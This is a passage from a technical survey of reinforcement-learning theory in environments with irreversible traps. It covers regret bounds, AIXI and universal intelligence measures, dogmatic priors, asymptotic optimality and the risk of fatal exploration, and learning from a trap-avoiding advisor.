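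They also prove that this caution has a drawback. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a certain reward of 1/2 per step, or try a door that gives no reward while it stays shut. In some versions of the world, the door opens with probability ε at each attempt, and the agent can get a reward of 1 per step behind it. In another version, the door never opens. No algorithm can have logarithmic regret when the door never opens and also learn in time polynomial in 1/ε when it can. In communicating MDPs, by contrast, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only logarithmically.

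Each attempt at a dead door adds 1/2 to the agent's regret, so an agent with logarithmic regret can make only about log T attempts. It needs about 1/ε attempts to get through a working door. At ε = 0.01 that is about 100 attempts, and log T doesn't reach 100 until T exceeds 10⁴³ steps. An agent that makes up to √T attempts gets through after about 10,000 steps.

So not knowing which states are reachable increases regret, even when no action does lasting damage. Fruit and colleagues' proof for TUCRL assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. Their description of TUCRL as efficient in any finite MDP is therefore broader than what they prove. The original panel violates the assumption, because an agent that enters Hell cannot return.

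### Regret that ignores how the agent got there

A definition of regret can also leave out the loss from falling into a trap. Jaksch and colleagues point out that Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman, who studied a similar optimistic algorithm, measure regret along the agent's own path, by how much better an optimal policy would do from each state the agent reaches. This measure has the same flaw as Hutter's proposal to count wrong decisions, since an agent in Hell has no further regret and counts as a success. Jaksch and colleagues instead compare the agent with an optimal policy on the path that the optimal policy would have taken.

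The same issue comes up in *online learning*, where an adversary sets the loss for each action in each round. The usual regret compares the agent's total loss with what it would have lost by playing some fixed action in every round. If the adversary reacts to the agent's past actions, this comparison changes the agent's actions but keeps the adversary's reactions to the old ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives this as the reason the usual regret has no natural interpretation against such an adversary.

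Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example in which an agent causes its own losses but has almost no regret. Whenever the agent plays a certain action, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the agent keeps playing that action, it has almost no regret because all the alternatives look just as bad. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had played a fixed action from the start and the adversary had reacted to those plays.

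No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Let p be the probability that the agent plays a particular action in the first round. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the agent started with that action, and 0 if it didn't. The agent's usual regret is zero, because its later choices don't affect its losses, but its policy regret is about pT. With two actions, the agent must start with one of them at least half the time, so the adversary can force a policy regret of about T/2. The panel example shows the same problem, but this version needs no states or transition probabilities.

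Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result by limiting the adversary's memory. If losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions, the agent can repeat each action for a batch of rounds much longer than m. Earlier actions affect only the first m rounds of each batch, so the average loss over the batch is close to what the agent would get by always playing that action. For ordinary bandits, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for standard regret. Over a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory plays the same role as a condition on recovery from mistakes that Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter had used for more general environments.

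### Where the guarantees apply

These results are strong for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. UCRL2 requires neither a prior over MDPs nor knowledge of the diameter, and its regret per step goes to zero in every MDP with finite diameter. Jaksch and colleagues show that a version that restarts its learning at intervals can also handle occasional changes in the environment, as long as the diameter stays bounded. Bandits, games and simulated tasks with restarts all allow recovery. According to Nguyen and Cheng, reinforcement learning has succeeded mostly in applications with a fast and accurate simulator.

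However, the guarantee is weaker for an agent with a limited lifetime. The agent eventually learns every version of the panel in which Hell has a door, for every finite N. But for any T, some versions have an N far larger than T, and in one of the two worlds with such a door the agent still loses close to T/2. A uniform guarantee therefore needs an upper limit on D.

Regret bounds for communicating MDPs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can't safely test this assumption, because it would have to enter a bad state to learn whether it could leave. The programmer of a simulator knows that a restart will work, but there is no guarantee that a patient will recover from a surgical robot's mistake.

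## Averaging over all computable environments, since 2000

The regret bounds for communicating MDPs leave out every environment with a trap. Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence, which dates from 2000, covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, including chance events, so it includes both button worlds. Since no policy does well in all of these environments, Hutter defined the ideal agent as the one that does best on average. This average requires a weight for each environment, and much of the later criticism concerns these weights.

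### AIXI

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict how a sequence continues, Solomonoff considered every program that could have produced it so far, and gave a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This puts numbers on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The length of the shortest program for something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K.

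Hutter's agent, AIXI, applies the same weights to programs that respond to actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It discards every environment program that would have answered its past actions with different observations or rewards.
2. It weights the remaining programs by their length.
3. It works out which policy has the highest weighted average of future reward, and takes that policy's next action.

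In terms of value, AIXI is the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν. There is no separate rule for exploration. AIXI experiments whenever the information is worth more, on average over the environments still in play, than the reward it gives up.

No algorithm can compute K, so nobody can build AIXI, and it serves as a theoretical standard. For the same reason, AIXI doesn't belong to the class of environments it averages over. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving agents a simplicity prior over whole universes that contain the agents.

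Suppose AIXI faces the two buttons, and the shortest program for the A-world has 100 bits while the one for the B-world has 103. If we ignore all other environments, the A-world has eight times the weight of the B-world, so its probability is 8/9. AIXI therefore presses A, even if it is in the B-world.

Solomonoff's predictor has a much stronger guarantee. On a deterministic binary sequence, it makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors. Hutter looked for a similar bound for agents and found that none exists, even without traps. In an example from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one of a large number of actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. With about a million actions, about 20 bits specify the right one, but the agent may have to try nearly all of them to find it, because each wrong action rules out only itself, while a wrong guess about a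 bit tells a predictor the right answer.

Hutter therefore suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do something similar with bandits when they put a uniform prior on each arm's chance of paying out, maximise the average reward under that prior, and call the result optimal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

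It follows that other agents can beat AIXI in any particular environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a policy based on a better estimate of the true environment does better there and probably worse elsewhere. An agent built with extensive knowledge of Earth could outperform AIXI on Earth and still have a lower average, since Earth is one of infinitely many environments.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

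Legg and Hutter turned the average into a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrive at the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here the sum is over computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a condition that replaces discounting. AIXI has the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps count of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue.

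Legg and Hutter also discuss a trap in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a few trials any sensible player says yes every time. But a player who says yes to the thirteenth note gets shot. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no then and live. Legg and Hutter hold that yes is still the more intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. They want a test to reward this on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

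This verdict is reasonable if games with a fatal thirteenth round are rare. They are rare under the simplicity weights, because a game in which yes always wins has a shorter description than one with an exception at round thirteen. If such exceptions were common, the same player would be reckless, and nothing in the first twelve rounds would reveal it.

The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, avoided the issue by restricting the tasks. The subject completes letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, and a computable variant of K measures how complex each sequence is. The subject's answers don't affect the sequences, so a mistake can't limit how well the subject does later. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-Test for leaving out environments that react to the agent. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed measures of universal intelligence in 2010, and *Intelligence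 via ultrafilters* (2019) lists these beside Legg and Hutter's measure and one by Bill Hibbard. All of these measures are meant to give higher scores to agents that collect more reward over the whole space of environments.

The Legg-Hutter score is awkward to turn into a test because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable. Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest generating environment programs at random and averaging the agent's results.

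### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, or admissible, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result seemed not to depend on the weights. Hutter treated Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

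The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then take different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever (Heaven) if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever (Hell) if it takes any other. Both policies collect the same rewards until their actions differ, after which π gets 1 forever and σ gets 0. So σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such an environment a "buddy" of π. It is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

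The buddy environment is the two-button panel preceded by a delay. The proof would also work without a trap, using an environment that gives π one extra reward at the step where the two policies first diverge and gives both the same rewards afterwards. This only requires that rewards at that step have nonzero weight. Pareto optimality becomes trivial because the class contains, for every policy, an environment that favors it.

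In a problem with only two environments, the condition excludes dominated actions. But the class of all computable environments always contains another environment in which the dominated action is better.

### Dogmatic priors

This leaves the average over environments, which depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter also show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor. Unlike their first result, this one relies on traps.

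For any computable policy π and ordinary universal mixture ξ, we can define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. A new mixture gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number. This mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior. After normalization, ν has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has probability ε/(1 + ε).

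With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that leaving π leads to Hell. In the remaining 5% of cases, it can earn a reward of at most 1 per step, so leaving is worth at most 0.048. If the agent expects more than 0.05 from following π, it keeps doing so.

The agent also never changes its mind, because ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations while it follows π, so no amount of data shifts the odds between them. Suppose a bandit's first arm pays 0.1 per round and its second pays 1, and π always pulls the first. After a million pulls, the agent knows what the first arm pays but is still 95% sure that the second leads to Hell. It may try something else only if its expected reward under π falls to about 0.05, because it then has so little to lose.

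Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and Kosoy calls the condition *Bayesian paranoia*. The agent makes no error of reasoning, and it could be right, since ν is a possible world in which anyone who left π would regret it. An outside observer who knows that the second arm is harmless can see that avoiding it is a mistake, but the agent could find out only by taking the risk it is avoiding.

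Even in an easy task, such as earning 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold the agent to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent does predict well if it cares only about the next reward, because expected punishment later then doesn't affect its choices. Another exception is ergodic MDPs, where an agent can always get back to where it was. There the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible value, provided that the agent becomes more and more farsighted.

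An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure when the measure uses a different universal prior. Changing only the measure's prior can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose the measure puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to Hell and every other first action leads to Heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Under a suitable prior, a policy that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

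Agents with a finite lifetime of m steps can also have an *indifference prior*, which doesn't involve Hell. Under this prior, m random bits scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. On average over the scrambles, the agent's choices make no difference, so every policy is optimal.

### Can a better prior help?

These priors are contrived, but a more sensible one would still have weights 2^(−K) that depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine). Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, since a fixed translator can turn programs in one language into programs in the other. This is harmless for prediction, because a constant number of extra bits leads to a bounded number of extra errors. But an agent facing the two buttons can press only once. If the B-world takes 100 bits to describe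 in another language and the A-world takes 103, AIXI presses B.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the language. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the languages were simple. The dogmatic prior shows that the effect can be as large as possible if the languages aren't simple. One might then require that each candidate language and some standard language can simulate each other using short translators. This would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but not those about simple ones such as "always press A". At ε = 0.05, a language with a dogmatic prior needs a translator of only about 5 bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is long only if π is complicated. Leike and Hutter object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice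 of the standard language. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by weighting languages according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

The econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that the Legg-Hutter measure is the ordinary Bayesian criterion with one particular prior. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. In their view, decision theory also gives no basis for calling averaging more intelligent than maximin or minimax regret.

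Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, though. There are infinitely many computable environments and their weights must add up to a finite number, so they cannot all have equal weight. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, so under every prior the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. This constrains the weights only in the limit, so it gives no reason to weight the A-world above the B-world or to think a fatal thirteenth round unlikely.

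The best defence of averaging is probably that an agent needs some prior anyway, and a moderate one leads to sensible behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and finds a new lever. With probability h the lever leads to Hell. Otherwise it is equally likely to raise the agent's income to 1 for good or to change nothing. For a patient agent, pulling the lever is worth 0.75(1 − h), so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls it if h is below 1/3. It accepts some risk without needing proof that the lever is safe. The dogmatic agent behaves differently only because its h is 0.95. Forcing it to explore would overcome its dogmatism, but it would then also pull levers that actually lead to Hell.

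What counts as a moderate h depends on the agent's world, and a prior over all computable environments contains no information about that. Genewein and colleagues accept that one may criticise average performance over all computable worlds as the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. They write that restricting the class of environments would require strong additional assumptions. A softer option is to change the language that defines complexity. In practice, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it, which in effect replaces the universal prior with one fitted to our world. Evolution may have done something similar for animals. For Dominitz and Manski, too, much of intelligence lies in choosing a realistic set of possible environments. Too small a set assumes things the agent doesn't know,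 while too large a set discards some of what it does know.

### Histories that end

Another feature of AIXI's prior affects how AIXI treats danger. Some environment programs eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can separate these from the ones that run forever, so the mixture has to include both. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, it isn't obvious what the missing 0.1 stands for.

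The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed that it works exactly like a chance of moving to a state with a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are always positive or zero, AIXI therefore treats the end of a history as Hell. If all rewards are negative, 0 is the best the agent can get, so it seeks its own death.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, see no strong reason to equate a program that stops with an agent that dies. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The prior then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the gap, and the agent values a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. This lowest value equals a *Choquet integral*, a generalisation of the ordinary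 average. AIXI's average therefore contains a small maximin problem. When 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the worst way to fill the gap is with zeros, so the new value is the same as the old one.

Treating the end of a history as death or as ignorance gives different values when the lowest possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2 there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the end means death, with no further reward, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, and the agent should choose action 1. If the end means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, then even the worst continuation gives 1 per step. Always taking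 action 2 then has a value of 4/3, and the agent should choose action 2.

Wyeth and Hutter also let the agent assign a utility to each whole history, finite or infinite, instead of adding up rewards. To ensure that a best policy exists, they require the utility to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens far in the future can change it only a little. Without continuity, there could be a button that gives utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

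They don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. An older proposal, going back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the two-action example, this would remove the danger and make action 2 worth 2.

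## Asymptotic optimality and the danger of exploring enough to reach it, since 2011

A guarantee that covered every computable environment would not depend on a prior, unlike AIXI's behaviour. The two-button example shows that no agent can have low regret in all of these environments, but an agent might still meet a weaker guarantee, that it eventually acts optimally from whatever situation it is in by then.

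Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made this promise precise. Let h be the agent's history up to step t. The agent's *gap* at that step is

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h),

where V*(μ, h) is the highest value that any policy can still achieve in the true environment μ after h, and V(π, μ, h) is the value of the agent's own policy π after h. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its gap goes to zero as t grows, in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

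Both values in the gap start from the agent's actual history, so the gap, like Hutter's count of wrong decisions, leaves out the loss from falling into a trap. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both button worlds. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and think it is probably unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

### Which agents can keep the promise

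Asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose the action *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 0. To become optimal, an agent must eventually stop taking long runs of *down*. But a second environment could be identical except that, after a certain time, 29 *downs* in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further *down*. With γ = 0.99, the run forfeits about a quarter of the agent's value, so unlocking the reward is worth about 3/4. A deterministic agent that has stopped taking such runs never discovers this and stays at 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter used an argument of this kind to prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

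Weak asymptotic optimality is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all the environments in the class and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of the right actions.

This agent isn't computable, and no computable deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent deviates from the policy, so the policy itself earns nothing. Very farsighted agents fail too. If the discount weight of step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step 1,000 gives as much weight to the next 1,000 steps as to everything after them. It would have to run experiments as long as its entire past, and each would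 take up a fixed share of its time.

Random choice gets around the first impossibility. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter describe an agent called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its horizon stays bounded. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t does so about 14 times in the first million steps and infinitely often overall, yet its expected loss at step t shrinks to zero as t grows. A deterministic agent can't spread its exploration this way, because its probability of exploring at each step is either 0 or 1. Inq's own exploration probability depends on how much it expects to learn, and it goes to zero because Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn.

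### Why Bayes-optimal agents can fail

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that it isn't, and extended the result to every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

An example in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how this happens without traps or a dogmatic prior. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent's prior puts probability 1/2 on action 1 always giving 0 and spreads the rest over the possible values of i, with less on later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

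At the start, action 1 has a 1/4 chance of paying. Trying it once and going back to action 0 if it fails has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. So the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

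The agent made no mistake by its own standard, since one more test was a bad bet. A Bayes-optimal agent also doesn't have to fail everywhere. Lattimore and Hutter cite an earlier theorem of Hutter's that if some policy's gap goes to zero on every possible history in every environment of a class, then AIXI's gap does too. The class of all computable environments is too large for any policy to meet that condition.

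### Thompson sampling

An agent can also keep exploring by randomly choosing which environment to treat as the true one. Leike and colleagues studied this method, *Thompson sampling*, in general environments, which never reset. As in PSRL, the agent draws the environment from its posterior, but it draws a new one after each *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight.

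With probability 1, the posterior probability of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, or others like it, and learns what the best policy yields. If a policy would earn more in a false environment, the agent will at some point draw that environment, try the policy and find that it earns less than predicted. Leike and colleagues proved that the *expected* gap goes to zero in every environment of any countable class. This result still allows serious mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero.

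Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose steady work gives 1/2 per step, and a two-step detour gives nothing unless a treasure has appeared at the end of it. Even if no treasure ever appears, the agent has to check infinitely often, since one might have appeared since its last visit. Halfway through each detour, it would do better to turn back, but it is committed to its sampled belief that the treasure is there and goes on. At γ = 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often, though increasingly rarely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved convergence in mean and left weak asymptotic optimality open.

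This exploration can lose a lot of reward. In another of their examples, one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent doesn't know which arm gives 1. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the 0.99 arm and has a regret of 1, while a Thompson sampler searches for the arm that gives 1 and has a regret of about 50.

### Recoverability

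An agent with a vanishing gap can still have enormous regret, because regret also counts what it lost on the way. Leike and colleagues found a condition under which the two agree. An environment μ is *recoverable* if

sup over π of | E under π* of V*(μ, h) − E under π of V*(μ, h) | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π* is the optimal policy for μ, h is the history up to step t, and E is the average over the histories that a policy produces. The first term is the best value still achievable after the agent has followed π* until step t, and the second is the best value still achievable after it has followed some other policy π instead. The supremum is the gap for the worst π. So in a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the optimal policy and get nearly as much from then on as if it had acted optimally from the start.

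Traps violate this condition. In the A-world, the first term is 1 at every step, but the second term is 0 for a policy that presses B, so the difference stays at 1 forever.

Leike and colleagues proved that in a recoverable environment, any agent whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret, if the discount function meets certain conditions. Recoverability ensures that the agent's position is almost as good as an ideal agent's would be, and the vanishing gap ensures that the agent makes nearly the most of that position. The discount conditions extend the result from discounted value to the undiscounted sum of rewards. They require that every step have some weight, that the weights decrease, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent might spend a fixed share of its life on experiments.

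Geometric discounting meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. At γ = 0.99, a mistake that loses 100 steps of reward reduces the agent's value by 63% whenever it happens, so the difference in the definition never goes to zero. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow roughly like √t. The same mistake then reduces value by about 39% at step 10,000 and 5% at step 1,000,000.

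Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. An agent with γ = 0.5 prefers a reward of 1 now and 0.1 per step afterwards to a steady 0.4 per step, so it earns 0.3 less at every later step than the steady option would have given.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

Leike and colleagues also warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since a trap might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem about any event E, though they mostly have in mind the agent's destruction. E is *accessible infinitely often* if a kind of situation that a computer program can recognise keeps recurring, and if some fixed computable course of action, followed for k steps from any such situation, always has at least a chance ε of causing E. Otherwise E becomes inaccessible.

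They also assume that there is "no Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. Given this, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent follows some course of action from a recurring situation only ten times in its life.
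2. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt and then gives a reward of 1 forever. It is computable, and an agent that stops at ten never notices the difference.
3. In this second environment, one more attempt has a value of 1 whenever the situation recurs. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so its gap doesn't go to zero. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
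4. The agent therefore makes infinitely many attempts. If each one has at least a chance ε of destroying it, the probability that it survives n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

With ε = 0.001, the agent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time.

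The no-Heaven assumption makes an exception for an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward and so has no reason to explore further. The exception doesn't help the known algorithms, because Thompson sampling, Inq and a related agent called BayesExp try everything regardless of their reward. Cohen and colleagues ran all three in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Each agent explored until it fell into a trap.

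Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. An autopilot that can't crash the plane, for example, probably can't steer it either. But the formal condition covers more than the word suggests. Suppose a dangerous experiment kills the agent with probability 1/4 the first time, 1/8 the second, 1/16 the third and so on, because its equipment improves. The agent then has at least an even chance of surviving infinitely many experiments. Its destruction counts as inaccessible because the chance of death eventually falls below any positive threshold, even though the agent has lost no abilities.

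The proof also relies on environments in which the eleventh attempt at something pointless or deadly leads to Heaven. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he couldn't settle the question, but he thought it very unlikely and never jumped, whereas an asymptotically optimal child would have to. The theorem doesn't apply to anyone willing to rule out such environments beforehand, but the guarantee then no longer covers every computable environment.

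### Weaker promises

Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous world. They think it is more reasonable to stop exploring, as AIXI does. But AIXI's prior determines which risks it avoids, so the problem of choosing a prior remains.

They propose a guarantee that the agent's value will eventually be at least that of a given benchmark policy, such as a mentor's. They know of no stronger guarantee for general environments that doesn't doom the agent. One could extend the idea to the best of a restricted set of policies by replacing V* with the highest value within the set. If no policy in the set ever pulls an untested lever, the agent can match them all without pulling it.

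The value of such a guarantee depends on which policies are in the set. A policy that does nothing, for example, is easy to match. If the set contains both "press A" and "press B", and the comparison starts before the press, the two-button problem arises again.

### A limit in time and a limit in the discount rate

Asymptotic optimality and learnability both concern the long run, but they take different limits. Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount function fixed and lets the agent's age go to infinity, so earlier losses stop counting. Learnability lets γ approach 1 and measures value from the first step, so a permanent loss counts in full. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons, there is no gap between its value and the optimal value after the press, but its regret is 1/2 at every γ.

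Learnability doesn't imply asymptotic optimality either. An agent with γ = 0.9999 could test the arms of a bandit for 100 steps, which carry about 1% of the total weight, and then stay with the arm that looks best. It may pick the wrong arm, and then its gap never closes. But if the test period grows like 1/√(1 − γ), the family of policies still learns the class, though no policy in it is asymptotically optimal. For an agent that can die, the limit as γ → 1 is more informative, because death doesn't count as success there.

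### Universal AI without a model of the world

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) extended the older kind of guarantee to an agent that never models its environment. Their agent, AIQI, uses its history to predict the discounted reward it will get after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability τ.

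Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable parameters, AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below any chosen tolerance with probability 1. The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct predictions about its own future rewards. These rewards depend on AIQI's policy, so the condition is partly circular, but a theoretical device called a reflective oracle can satisfy it.

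The theorem still holds in environments with traps, but it guarantees much less there. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the proof requires τ to be at most 0.0001. Suppose τ has this value and one of AIQI's ten actions always leads to Hell. Random exploration picks that action with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step. Over the next hundred steps, roughly the agent's horizon, the chance of picking it this way is only 0.1%, so it hardly affects the gap. Within a million steps, AIQI almost certainly ends up in Hell, where its gap is zero because no policy can do better there.

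Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI is eventually almost Bayes-optimal, but this comparison, too, starts from AIQI's current history. AIQI sooner or later takes the fatal action, which AIXI would never take if its prior made the danger clear. After that, AIQI does as well as AIXI would from the same history.

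## Learning from an advisor who avoids traps, since 2017

An agent that can't safely test a dangerous action may be able to ask someone who already knows about it. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, which Kosoy has developed since 2017, the agent has one extra action that lets an *advisor* make the current choice. The advisor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and what happened next. Clouse studied a similar arrangement in 1997 under the name "ask for help", but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it.

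If the advisor knows which of the two buttons is right, the agent can delegate once and go to Heaven. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because each of the agent's hypotheses now pairs an environment with an advisor's policy. The class includes the A-world with an advisor who presses A and the B-world with an advisor who presses B, but not the A-world with an advisor who presses B. Regret bounds of this kind therefore assume that the advisor is good, instead of assuming that there are no traps, as bounds for communicating MDPs do. How the advisor came to know the traps is a separate question.

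### An advisor who knows the reward

In the earliest version, *delegative inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), only the advisor sees the reward, so the agent has to work out from the advisor's choices both what is safe and what is good. The advisor is a *soft maximiser*, which means that it is less likely to take an action the more value the action loses:

probability of action a ≤ e^(−β × value lost by a) × probability of the advisor's most likely action.

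The number β measures how rational the advisor is. Let t be the agent's horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proved that any countable class of environments with such advisors is learnable if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The environments don't have to be MDPs.

At a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000. With β = 10,000, the advisor's probability of taking an action that loses everything must be at most e^(−10,000). But an action that wastes a single step loses only a millionth of the value, so the advisor can take it 99% as often as the best action.

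Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. One leads to Hell, and the other two leave the agent where it is, with a reward of 0 or 1 for that step. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so there are six possible environments. An advisor with β = 10,000 practically never takes the fatal action, but it takes the rewarding one only about 1% more often than the useless one. An agent that always delegated would get about half of the achievable reward. Kosoy's agent delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on. Detecting a difference of 1% takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations, which is again t^(2/3).

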